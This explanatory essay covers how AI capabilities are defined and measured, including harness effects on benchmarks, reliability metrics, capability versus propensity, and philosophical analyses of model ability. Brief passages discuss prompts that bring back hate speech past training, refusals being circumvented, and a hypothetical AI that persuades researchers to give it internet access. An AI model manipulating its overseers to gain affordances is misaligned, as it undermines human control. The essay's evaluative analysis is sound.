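# How AI capabilities are measured, grow through training, and depend on the setting in which a system is used

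## What an AI capability is and what surrounds the model

An AI capability is something an AI model or system can do, such as translating a contract or finding the fault in a program. Developers announce new capabilities with each release, and safety evaluators test the same models for dangerous capabilities. People use the word loosely, so a claim that an AI "can" do something may refer to the trained network alone, the network with the software and tools around it, or the results people get when they work with it.

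An example from July 2026 shows how much a model's score can depend on what surrounds the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Its tasks are two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules by trying things. A model plays them through a harness, the software that gives it prompts and tools and manages its context (the text it has in view). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, and 38.3% on the same games with two settings changed.

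Both settings concern memory. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, which left GPT-5.6 Sol with a record of past moves and some brief notes but none of the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The trained network was the same in both runs.

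OpenAI prefers the higher score as a description of what the model can do because its own products run with both settings on, though the company also benefits from that choice. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, had kept its harness plain to make a model's shortcomings easier to see and comparisons between companies fairer. In a reply reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out any harness built to solve the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can switch on, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of results. According to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it uses the shared harness to compare models on equal terms, and the provider's own context management to find out how well a model performs with the features its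 maker designed for it. Publishing both is a sensible way to run a leaderboard, but it doesn't settle which result people mean when they say that a model "can" play these games.

### The parts of an AI system

A model is a trained network, identified by its architecture (the layout of the network) and its weights (the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it). An AI system usually includes more than the model. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues list among its parts the standing prompts, the databases from which it retrieves text, and the arrangements that feed the output of one model call into another. For example, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

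An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and adjusts to what happens along the way. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a model plus a harness. They divide the harness into six parts: an observation interface, a context manager, a control loop, an action interface, a store for files and records, and a layer that checks and constrains the rest. These parts are easier to follow in a single task, such as the one in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* where a coding agent has to fix a program that lets people log in with an empty password.

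The weights are set before the task starts and do not change while the agent works. The network takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file itself.

The harness begins by assembling a prompt with standing instructions, a description of the flaw and a list of the available tools. The prompt's contents can change what the system is able to do. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a model that has no capability for cyber attacks. If its system prompt contains the documentation for attack software, the system may show a dangerous capability that the model alone lacks.

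The model then writes a request to use a tool, for example to read the files that handle logins. The harness checks the request, runs it if the permissions allow, and adds the result to the context. The model makes further requests to edit a file and run the program's tests. Sharkey and colleagues use the term "affordances" for resources and opportunities for acting on the world, such as these tools and internet access.

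The record of all this grows and may exceed the amount of text the model can take in at once. The harness must then delete, summarise or store part of it, and every later step depends on what remains. OpenAI changed this part of the harness for ARC-AGI-3.

If the first edit fails the tests, the control loop can feed the error message back and let the model try again. This retry is part of the same trial, Anthropic's term for one attempt at a task, and the model can see what went wrong. Because a model's output varies from run to run, evaluators also run several trials of the same task, each starting clean with nothing carried over from the others. A report that an agent had "five attempts" could therefore mean five tries within one trial or five separate trials, which are quite different tests.

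A trial needs a stopping rule, which may be a cap on turns or computation, a passed test, or a message from the model that it has finished. A run that fails under a cap of ten turns might have succeeded with thirty.

To score the attempt in Anthropic's example, two test programs check that the repaired login rejects an empty password and a missing one, and a language model grades the quality of the code. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, a record of everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state in which the agent left its environment. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. A flawed grader can fail a good solution, as when a task asks for a script without saying where to save it and the tests look in only one place.

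These choices affect the score, even though people other than the model's trainers often make them. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) objects to publishing a score with only the model's name, because changing the harness can change one model's score by more than ten percentage points.

### Training, and computation at the time of use

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, and it learns to predict them. When a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that later predictions tend to be more accurate. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned many patterns but which developers have not yet adapted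 for a particular use.

Post-training changes the weights again, usually with much less computation. One method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on chosen examples, such as a large set of radiological images. Another is reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from human judgements of which answers are better, or from a program that checks the answer, for example by verifying a sum or running a software test. The second approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A third method, distillation, trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Developers tend to alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them.

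Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses while working on a task. It does not change the model's weights. A model can use it to write a chain of thought, which is a series of intermediate steps before the answer, or to generate several answers and compare them. The same weights may therefore give better results with more inference compute, so a model's effective capabilities can rise after its developer has finished training it. These gains still depend partly on training, because post-training teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of thought.

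Prompts, tools and retrieval databases also leave the weights unchanged. But developers sometimes fine-tune a model again after release, so a product may run on different weights from the ones evaluators tested.

### Four claims that share the word "can"

Someone who says that a model can do the login repair may mean only that it did so once. One success proves that success was possible under those conditions, but it gives little idea of how often to expect another. A single failure is no more informative. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists some causes of failure that don't reflect a lack of capability: an unstable generation, ambiguous wording in the question, or an error in the software that reads the answer.

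A stronger claim is that the model does it reliably. Two measures with confusingly similar names keep this apart from the claim about a single success. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a model succeeds on 75% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, then over three attempts:

pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

pass^3 = 0.75³ ≈ 42%

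Both the upper and lower figures are accurate, and which one matters depends on the use. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that customers need to succeed every time.

Some researchers include reliability in the definition of capability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the model's probability of success. A task is out of reach if the probability is practically zero, and the model has a stable capability if the probability passes a threshold δ. The model sometimes solves the tasks in between, and the threshold keeps lucky guesses on them from counting as capability. The mathematics doesn't determine δ, so a programmer who can check each result in seconds might accept a low value, while a hospital could not. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop* adds the requirement that performance hold up across a group of similar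 tasks. A model that repairs one login flaw every time but fails on similar flaws would be repeatable without meeting this requirement.

Saying that a model can do a task may also mean that it could do the task under better conditions, with a clearer prompt, another tool or more computation. This claim is hypothetical and means little until the speaker names the conditions. Evaluators call the work of bringing out a model's best performance elicitation. Prompts and tools leave the model's weights unchanged, but elicitation can also include fine-tuning, which changes them. After enough fine-tuning, it may be unclear whether the result shows what the original model could do or what a new model can do.

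Finally, the claim may be about a person, namely that a programmer can make the repair with the model's help. The measure is uplift, the difference between what people achieve with an AI system and without it. An uplift study needs a baseline, such as people who have the internet but no AI. This claim neither follows from the others nor implies them. A model that never completes the repair alone might still help an experienced programmer by pointing to the right file. If a programmer would have managed the repair anyway, even a model that completes it every time adds nothing.

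### Capability and propensity

All four claims differ from a claim about what a system tends to do, which researchers call its propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that assigns staff to tasks. The system can find the most productive allocation when it has no information about age or gender. When it has that information, it favours some groups, and the allocations get worse. An evaluator who saw only the poor allocations might mistake this tendency for a lack of ability.

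The same work puts the difference into mathematics. A standard model from psychological testing gives the chance of success on a task as

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. At θ = b the chance is one half, and more ability always helps. Propensities don't behave like this. A lean towards younger workers can spoil an allocation, and so can a lean towards older ones. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply two curves, one that rises at a lower limit b₁ and one that falls at an upper limit b₂:

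P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and A scales the peak to 1. Success is likely when θ lies between the two limits and becomes less likely outside them. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve drops out and the formula reduces to the one for capability. In this scheme, a capability is the special case in which having more of a trait never makes success less likely.

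Propensity may also depend on the surroundings. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a procedure that shifts a model along a scale from −3 to +3 using only the system prompt.

### Three views and five questions

On one view, capability is a stable property of the trained model that explains why the model succeeds on some tasks and fails on others. Scores are imperfect evidence of that property, so a poor harness can distort the model's score without changing its capability.

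A second view attributes capability to the whole system in its setting, including its tools, permissions and computing budget. On this view, GPT-5.6 Sol with its past reasoning and GPT-5.6 Sol without it are two systems, each with its own capability.

Another view is that AI capability resembles human skill. The labour economist Francis Green describes skill as productive (it produces value), expandable (training can enhance it) and social (society determines what counts as skill). Green is writing about people, so anyone who extends his account to AI has to show where the resemblance holds.

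The views part on five questions:

1. What do tests measure? It could be a lasting trait of the model, or only how one arrangement performed on one set of tasks.
2. What does training add? A later stage of training may teach new abilities or may strengthen those that an earlier stage left behind.
3. How much do tools, harness and computing budget change results, and does a better harness reveal a capability or create one?
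4. What do people and organisations achieve with the same model, and does any of that belong to the model's capability?
5. Who decides what counts as capable? Somebody has to choose the tasks, the conditions and the pass mark.

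## The view that capability is a stable property of the model

If capability belongs to the model, then GPT-5.6 Sol was equally good at the ARC-AGI-3 games before and after OpenAI changed the memory settings, and the official harness kept it from showing all of its ability. People already talk about human skill this way when they say that a pianist without a piano still knows how to play.

The most detailed defence of this view for AI is *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), in which the philosophers Harding and Sharadin apply a long debate about human abilities to language models. They focus on general abilities, such as being able to hit a home run, rather than the ability to hit one on the next pitch. They leave open whether a language model is an agent, since people also ascribe abilities to things without minds, as when they say that a warmer atmosphere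 can hold more moisture.

### Reliability, competence and coincidence

Harding and Sharadin imagine someone called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. To find out, an evaluator has to choose some vases, decide what counts as a correct judgement, and set the background conditions, such as the lighting and how long Kevin may look. For a language model, the background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the rule that picks each next word from the model's output.

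In the simplest protocol, Kevin judges one vase under one set of conditions. He has the ability if he judges it correctly and lacks it if he doesn't. Harding and Sharadin call this naive and add three requirements: reliability, a distinction between competence and performance, and non-coincidence.

Reliability matters because Kevin could get one vase right by guessing. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every word at random. This program could, by luck, give any answer a language model gives, but hardly anyone would say it has the language model's abilities. The evaluator therefore needs to test Kevin on a range of vases, or a model on a range of questions. For something like hate speech, though, even one success may be a concern.

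Competence is an underlying ability, and performance is what a person does with it on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965 to separate knowledge of a language from its use. A failure can be misleading because a person may misjudge a vase in a dark room or while distracted and still have the ability to judge it correctly. Harding and Sharadin think the distinction fits language models well, because small changes in conditions alter what the models do. Including a few worked examples in the prompt improves results on many tasks, as does an instruction to reason step by step. Harding and Sharadin argue that these prompts change how the capability is brought out but leave the capability itself unchanged.

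This view is plainly right in some cases. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a base model taking a false-belief test, which checks whether someone can tell that another person believes something untrue. The model can't answer in the format the test requires, but it may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to alternative completions. Human participants in such tests often get instructions and practice trials that models don't get. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) lists other reasons why a model might perform below its competence: extra demands unrelated to the ability under test, limits on computation, and interference between processes inside the network.

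The distinction also makes it easy to excuse any failure. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on a family of ordering problems that varied in complexity. Strong models did reasonably well over limited ranges of complexity but did not meet the study's condition for competence across the whole family. The paper concludes that a higher score may mean only that a model succeeds over a wider range. A defender of the models' competence could reply that they knew how to solve the problems but ran out of computation on the hard ones, much as a person who can multiply will fail with twenty-digit numbers in their head. That reply is fair only if the defender can say what result would have shown a lack of competence. For instance, if computation was the obstacle, more of it should help.

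Non-coincidence requires that the model succeed because it has the ability. Kevin might judge every vase correctly because he has memorised the labels, or because he sorts the vases by condition and the forgeries in this collection happen to be the battered ones. Either way, he would be reliable on these vases without being able to detect forgeries.

As an example for a language model, Harding and Sharadin use the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model correctly answers 57, but it has followed an instruction without adding the numbers. Real tests have produced the same problem. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues found that BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether premises imply a conclusion largely by using shortcuts, such as accepting a conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong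 answer. Researchers who tested GPT-4's causal reasoning found that it had memorised most of a standard dataset of causes and effects.

### A model can do what it would do if it "tried"

These demands count against a definition that Harding and Sharadin think most people in machine learning accept without stating it. They call it the orthodox analysis:

A model can do X if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably does X.

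The orthodox analysis requires reliability, and it allows for abilities that a test misses, because a model that fails under one set of conditions may succeed under another. But it also counts correct answers that don't come from the ability in question. Suppose an evaluator writes a prompt template that always includes the correct sum and tells the model to repeat it. Under these conditions the model reliably answers every addition problem correctly, so the orthodox analysis implies that it can add.

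Harding and Sharadin repair the definition with an "if". They call the result the conditional analysis of model abilities:

A model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds in doing X whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X.

In short, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks and don't assume that a model has a will or intentions. Their behavioural test for trying is that the output should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task and stay the same when she changes something that doesn't.

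If a model is trying to add 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The "output 57" prompt fails the first condition because the model will still output 57 when the numbers change. A prompt that asks for a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second because the output is likely to change even if the evaluator only replaces the plus sign with "plus". The test doesn't require a correct answer. A model that answers 56, and then 57 when 23 becomes 24, may well be trying to add and getting it wrong.

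To run an evaluation, the evaluator prepares many questions and several sets of background conditions, and runs the questions under each set. She discards the outputs that fail the test for trying, then checks how often the model succeeded on the rest. If it succeeded reliably under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability. If she had to discard nearly all the outputs, little evidence remains, and Harding and Sharadin advise against drawing conclusions from it.

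When developers use human preferences to train a model away from hate speech, the model produces much less of it, but a suitable prompt can often bring it back. On the conditional analysis, this is because the training made the model try less often but left its ability mostly intact. The same distinction applies to prompting techniques. Worked examples can show a model which task to attempt, while step-by-step reasoning raises its chance of success once it attempts the task.

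The definition also affects how models should be compared. A prompt that suits one model may make another do badly, so identical conditions may be unfair. Harding and Sharadin would test each model under the conditions that suit it best, and rule out prompts that give the answer away by requiring that the model try. OpenAI's argument for the higher ARC-AGI-3 score is similar. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), which offers guidance for evaluators, adopts Harding and Sharadin's definition and the distinction between competence and performance.

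### Where "trying" runs into trouble

Harding and Sharadin admit that their behavioural test won't always work. In translation, almost any change to the input matters to the task, so the evaluator has few irrelevant details to vary. The test also can't distinguish between abilities that would produce the same outputs in every situation, as understanding a sentence and tracking which words tend to occur together might. In such cases an evaluator may have to look inside the network.

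An older objection to defining ability in terms of trying is that someone may be unable to try. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) retells a case from the philosopher Keith Lehrer in which someone offers Larry a bowl of red candy. Larry has a pathological aversion to red candy and cannot bring himself to try to take a piece. He would succeed if he tried, so the definition implies that he can take a piece, which seems false.

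Kittle argues that the usual repairs are circular. Philosophers who define ability through trying generally treat trying as a way of acting, so they have to explain what it is to be able to try, which is the question about ability they started with. This objection applies less to Harding and Sharadin, because their "trying" is a pattern in a model's outputs, and they can check for it without first settling what the model is able to do. But Larry's case still has a counterpart in AI. If training ensured that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech, most people would say it had removed the ability, even though it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried.

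Harding and Sharadin see this problem and suggest a possible amendment. Under it, the model must also have some action practically available to it that would lead to success, and an action is available to the extent that the model gives a real probability to outputs that would carry it out. The amendment handles the case, but it makes what a model can do depend partly on what it is likely to do, which blurs the line between capability and propensity at this extreme. The difficulty is mostly theoretical for present models, since people can often get around their refusals.

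### Capabilities as dispositions

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, defend the same view using the science of measurement. They treat a capability as a disposition, which is a stable feature defined by what a thing would do under certain conditions. Fragility is the standard example. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would probably break if struck hard enough.

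Dispositions have a causal basis. A glass breaks because of something about the glass together with the force of the blow. Dispositions also come in degrees, which is an advantage over a definition that gives only yes or no. One glass may be more fragile than another even if nobody has tested the two in the same way. Measuring a disposition doesn't require knowing the mechanism behind it. An engineer can find the force at which a glass breaks without understanding its molecular structure, and Voudouris and colleagues think evaluators can likewise find the point at which a model starts to fail without knowing what goes wrong inside it.

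Once an evaluator has specified which system she is measuring, the measurement takes three steps:

1. Propose which features of the situation affect the behaviour.
2. Define and measure those features without reference to how the system performs.
3. Hold the system fixed, vary the features, and record how the probability of the behaviour changes.

The result is a function, which Voudouris and colleagues write as

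p(v | π, θ)

Here v stands for the behaviour, such as a correct answer, π for the features of the situation, and θ for the hidden properties of the system. For arithmetic, π might include the number of steps in a problem, the number of digits, and the amount of carrying. The capability is the whole relationship between these features and success. An evaluator could summarise it, for instance, by the largest number of steps at which the model still usually succeeds.

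Suppose two models each solve 60% of a set of arithmetic problems spread evenly from one to ten steps in length. One solves every problem of up to six steps and none of the longer ones. The other solves 60% at every length. Despite their equal averages, the first model is better for four-step problems and the second is better for eight-step problems.

This is why Voudouris and colleagues say that benchmark averages don't measure capabilities. They compare a benchmark to a strange way of taking the temperature of a cup of tea. Someone dips in several tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands, and counts how many react. Five of the eight do, so the temperature is recorded as 62.5%. Hotter tea would get a higher score, but the number depends on which objects were dipped in. They criticize the usual AI applications of item response theory, a statistical method that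 infers how difficult questions are from which systems fail them, on similar grounds. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe newer methods that come closer to the three steps. Evaluators use a rubric to mark what each task demands, so the estimate for one system doesn't depend on which others took the test.

If the approach works, its main benefit would be predicting whether a model could do things that are too dangerous to test, such as attacking a power grid. Voudouris and colleagues hope that evaluators could vary the same kind of difficulty in harmless tasks and extrapolate from the results, much as engineers estimate how much load a material can bear without taking it to catastrophic failure. They acknowledge, however, that nobody yet has a mature theory of what makes a task hard for a language model. Their arithmetic example is a sketch without data. It shows how to measure a stable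 disposition if there is one, but whether the disposition is stable has to be tested. If a model's curve for arithmetic changed shape with every new prompt format, calling it one property of the model would explain very little.

Beverley, Limbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Capabilities*, define a capability as a disposition that some organism or group of organisms has, or had, an interest in seeing realised. A model's disposition to use a certain word too often, for example, would not be counted as a capability. A screwdriver was always disposed to lever the lid off a paint can, but this became a capability only when people had a use for it. The interest need not be a good one. A killer's lack of conscience is a capability from the point of view of a drug cartel that wants to hire him.

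Beverley and colleagues hold that a thing gains or loses a disposition only through a physical change in itself. A working heater keeps its capability even if someone encases it in concrete, and loses it when it breaks beyond repair. If one extends this to AI, a content filter around a model does not change the model's capabilities, while further training can. But their account makes only part of a capability intrinsic. A screwdriver's disposition to open a can is in the screwdriver, but it counts as a capability because people have an interest in opening the can.

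### Where the model ends

Calling capability a stable property of the model requires saying what the model is. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the function that its architecture and weights compute, which takes in a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score to each possible next token. They treat everything else, including the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, as a background condition. Beverley and colleagues would object that software has no capabilities, because it has no material parts, and that only the hardware running it has capabilities. The disagreement makes little difference for most purposes, since the same weights compute the same function on different chips.

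The division between the model and its tools makes a much bigger difference, and Harding and Sharadin call where they draw the line largely conventional. They chose the bare function because evaluators routinely vary the rest. They suggest counting a feature as part of the model to the extent that it stays the same in every evaluation. They add that when scaffolding becomes especially complex, such as when it chains many calls to a model, it seems appropriate to treat it as a change to the architecture that creates a new model.

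That is a large concession, because a coding agent with a control loop, file storage and several cooperating calls to a model might count as a new model with capabilities of its own. The two settings that OpenAI changed for ARC-AGI-3 look more like background conditions, so GPT-5.6 Sol had the same capability under both, even though its scores differed. Harding and Sharadin give no measure of complexity for deciding when a harness creates a new model. As the harness becomes more elaborate, their position moves closer to the rival view that capability belongs to the whole system.

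Voudouris and colleagues also say there is "no universally correct choice of subject", but that evaluators must state which subject they chose. For example, a fragile glass in a protective box is still fragile, but an evaluator may want to assess either the glass alone or the glass and box together. In their account, a model with access to tools has different capabilities from the same model alone.

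The choice of what to count as part of the system can reverse a conclusion about whether a model has a capability. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a prompt that contains the manual for attack software. Under the conditional analysis, the prompt is a background condition, so a model that reliably succeeds when it has the manual and tries had the general ability before anyone supplied the manual. Voudouris and colleagues could instead treat the model and its manual as a separate subject with a capability that the model alone lacks. Both descriptions fit the same facts, so evaluators who report that a model "cannot" carry out an attack should state whether they allowed manuals.

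Even if people decide by convention what counts as part of a model, its capability need not be entirely a matter of convention. People decide by convention where a city's boundary runs, but once they have drawn it, the number of residents is a fact. Defenders of the stable-property view can say the same about models. Perrier (2025) gives convention a larger role in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that what counts as AI capability also depends on the measurement operations and scales that people choose. The city comparison doesn't fully answer this argument, since two evaluators could agree on a model's boundary and still disagree about what to count as arithmetic.

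### Stable, but only under certain conditions

Even with a fixed boundary, a capability may appear in some settings and not in others. Kittle discusses Ben, an excellent swimmer who is tied to a chair while a child drowns. Ben still has the general ability to swim, but he can't swim while tied up, which is what matters to the child. Harding and Sharadin make the same distinction for AI. If a perfect content filter blocked every harmful output, the model would keep its general ability to produce such outputs but would lack the ability in that deployment. Someone worried about theft of the weights should ask about the general ability, because a thief would run the model without the filter.

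A model can also have an ability in one deployment without having it in general. An auction house might safely employ Kevin as an expert even if he has only memorised his answers, as long as it sells only vases he has already seen. Likewise, a model that has memorised the answers to a set of questions will work well wherever people ask only those questions.

Different models may even need different conditions. Kittle imagines Mary, who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty, who can do it only to classical music. Testing them with the same music would not show what both can do. This supports testing each model under its own best conditions. But saying only that both can memorise a pack leaves out which music each needs. A concert organiser would need to know that, and a company choosing between two models is in a similar position.

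## The view that capability belongs to the whole system in its setting

A company that buys access to a model will run it with particular tools, permissions and stored data. On the second view, capability belongs to that whole arrangement, so a claim about what the model can do is incomplete without a description of the setup.

Sharkey and colleagues set out an early version of this view in 2023, while deciding what AI auditors should examine. They chose the AI system as their unit of analysis, which makes a bare model a special case: a system without added prompts or databases.

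### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of capability by the affordances each one assumes:

- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances.
- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it already has.
- Reachable capabilities are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with affordances it could obtain from its present position.

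A trained chatbot in cold storage has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but the capability is neither contextual nor reachable until someone loads the system and runs it. A running system without internet access may have the absolute capability to browse the web but not the contextual one. If GPT-4 couldn't add two six-digit numbers but could browse the web, it could find an online calculator and enter the numbers there, so six-digit addition would be reachable without being contextual.

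Every contextual capability is also reachable, and every reachable capability is also absolute. Absolute capabilities include much more than what a model can work out unaided. For example, six-digit addition is one of GPT-4's absolute capabilities because some possible set of affordances includes a calculator.

New affordances expand a system's contextual and reachable capabilities but don't change its absolute ones. Cutting the internet connection stops a system from browsing, but it could browse again if someone reconnected it. Training on a fixed body of text, by contrast, can greatly increase a model's absolute capabilities, even though all the model can do at the time is make predictions about that text.

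The difference between contextual and reachable capabilities matters most for very capable systems. Sharkey and colleagues imagine one whose only contact with the world is a terminal for communicating with researchers. Its contextual capabilities are small, but its reachable capabilities would be large if it could persuade the researchers to give it internet access.

### Is the harness inside the system or outside it?

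Absolute capabilities stay constant only if the system can be clearly separated from its affordances. Sharkey and colleagues list scaffolding, another word for the harness, both as part of a system and as something that determines its affordances, so it is unclear whether a new harness changes absolute capability.

They partly answer this by distinguishing scaffolding programs, which pass the output of one model call to another and influence affordances, from scaffolding prompts, which tell a model how to use those outputs and shape capabilities. They hold that changing a prompt changes absolute capability because the system then computes a different function, even with the same weights. But much of what a harness program does is assemble prompts. When OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol's past reasoning in the ARC-AGI-3 games, it changed a program, which changed the text that reached the model, so the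 change falls into both categories.

The manual for attack software raises the same problem. Adding it to the system's retrieval database may change the system's absolute capabilities, while giving the system internet access, with the manual online, changes only its affordances, even though the model may read the same pages in both cases.

Evaluators can avoid this problem by stating the subject of each evaluation, as Voudouris and colleagues recommend. Sharkey and colleagues describe Tree of Thought, an arrangement in which one AI system proposes several next steps towards an answer and a second judges which are promising. If the subject is the system that proposes steps, the other software in the arrangement is part of its surroundings. If the subject is the whole arrangement, that software is one of its components, so replacing it may change the arrangement's absolute capabilities. The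 three terms don't determine which subject to choose, but they work well once an evaluator has chosen one.

### The agent as a closed loop

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, published in May 2026, Zhang, Xu and colleagues give the harness a much larger role. They base their argument on control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how systems correct themselves. A heater on a timer is an open-loop system, because it runs for an hour whatever the temperature. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the temperature and switching the heater on or off in response. Zhang and colleagues treat the model as the open-loop part of an agent and the harness as the controller.

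At step t the agent has a state s_t, which includes the full context and any stored memory. The harness turns this state into a text c(s_t), and the model produces an action from the text:

a_t ~ π_θ(· | c(s_t))

Here π_θ is the model with weights θ, and ~ means the action a_t is a random draw from the probabilities the model assigns. The harness carries out the action and combines s_t, a_t and the result o_t into the next state.

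The model receives only c(s_t), so even an excellent model can't use an error message that the harness has deleted. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) confirms that the company's own interface keeps no record between turns, so the harness has to resend the past actions, tool descriptions and instructions each turn.

Zhang and colleagues name three quantities that they think determine whether an agent is reliable over a long task. Stability means that the agent's expected distance from its goal does not grow from one step to the next. Context drift is how far the context has moved from the material the agent started with. Control lag is the number of steps between when the harness detects an error and when the model receives a signal that could correct it. If an edit to the login program fails at step 12 and the model receives the signal at step 15, the lag is three steps, and the model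 has built on broken code in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues consider all three to be properties of the harness, so a better model makes fewer errors but does not change how the agent responds to them.

This claim is too strong. By their own account, the next state depends on a_t, which comes from the model, so the model also affects whether a step brings the agent closer to its goal. Memory can also depend on the model. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, counts summarising old material as part of the harness's work, but the same model writes the summaries. A better model could therefore write better summaries with the same harness. Control lag comes closest to depending on the harness alone, though a timely warning is useful only if the model can act on it.

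The closed loop does imply that memory and error recovery need a harness that supplies the right information. Zhang and colleagues proposed a further test of their account but had not run it when they published. They would shuffle the passages an agent retrieves, or slightly alter the numbers its tools return, and check whether these small disturbances change the results disproportionately.

### The Binding Constraint Thesis

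The loop shows that a harness is necessary, but not how much the choice of harness matters. Zhang and colleagues' Binding Constraint Thesis is that, for long tasks and comparable frontier models, changing the harness often moves scores at least as much as changing the model does.

Let B(M, H) be the score of model M under harness H. Harness variance, HV(M), is the variance of the scores across harnesses for a fixed model, and model variance, MV(H), is the variance across models for a fixed harness. The thesis is that HV is often comparable to or larger than MV.

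Scores also depend on how well a particular model and harness suit each other, so Zhang and colleagues split the total variance into three parts:

Var(B) = model part + harness part + interaction

The model part is the variance of the models' average scores across harnesses. The harness part is the variance of the harnesses' average scores across models. The interaction is what remains. These invented scores show how the split works:

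| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 | 56 | 64 |
| Model B | 52 | 60 | 56 |
| Average | 62 | 58 | 60 |

The models' averages are each 4 points from the overall average, so the model part is 4² = 16. The harnesses' averages are each 2 points from it, so the harness part is 2² = 4. If the two effects added up, model A under harness 1 would score 60 + 4 + 2 = 66. It scores 72, and the other three scores are also 6 points from the scores we would get by adding the effects, so the interaction part is 6² = 36.

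Model A wins under harness 1, and model B wins under harness 2. A large interaction like this supports the system view better than a large harness effect does, because it leaves no single ranking of the models. Someone who thinks capability belongs to the model could compare each model's best score, 72 for A and 60 for B, and rank A higher. But that ranking depends on which harnesses people have tried, and a third might reverse it.

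Zhang and colleagues restrict the thesis to tasks that take several steps of tool use, error recovery and context management, and to models close enough in ability that the choice of model doesn't outweigh every other factor. They say an experiment could falsify it by testing every model under every harness in these conditions and finding that average MV exceeds average HV.

That test doesn't quite match the thesis, which Zhang and colleagues also state as the claim that the harness part and the interaction together exceed the model part. Wang and colleagues prove that the interaction enters both averages equally, so it cancels out of the comparison, and the test depends only on whether the harness part exceeds the model part. In the example above, the harness part and the interaction add up to 40, which is more than the model part of 16, as the thesis claims. But average HV is 40 and average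 MV is 52, so under the test the same scores falsify the thesis. Anyone testing the thesis needs to say which version they mean.

Picking models because their scores are close also tends to make the variance between them small. Zhang and colleagues picked such models from a coding leaderboard, and they admit that leaderboard positions already mix the effects of model and harness. HV also depends on which harnesses are included, since adding one terrible harness would raise it. The thesis is therefore more convincing as a description of the choice between leading models than as a general law about what makes agents succeed.

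Results so far are mixed. Zhang and colleagues' own experiment fits the thesis. Wang and colleagues mostly found that changing the model had a larger effect than changing the harness, but they used fairly small open-weight models, which fall outside the thesis's stated scope. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that swapping harnesses changed about as many task outcomes as a rerun did.

### Could a better model do the harness's work?

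One reply is that the harness makes up for weaknesses that better models won't have. Anthropic makes a version of this argument from its experience building agents, saying that developers design a harness around what a model can't yet do, and the design goes out of date when the model improves.

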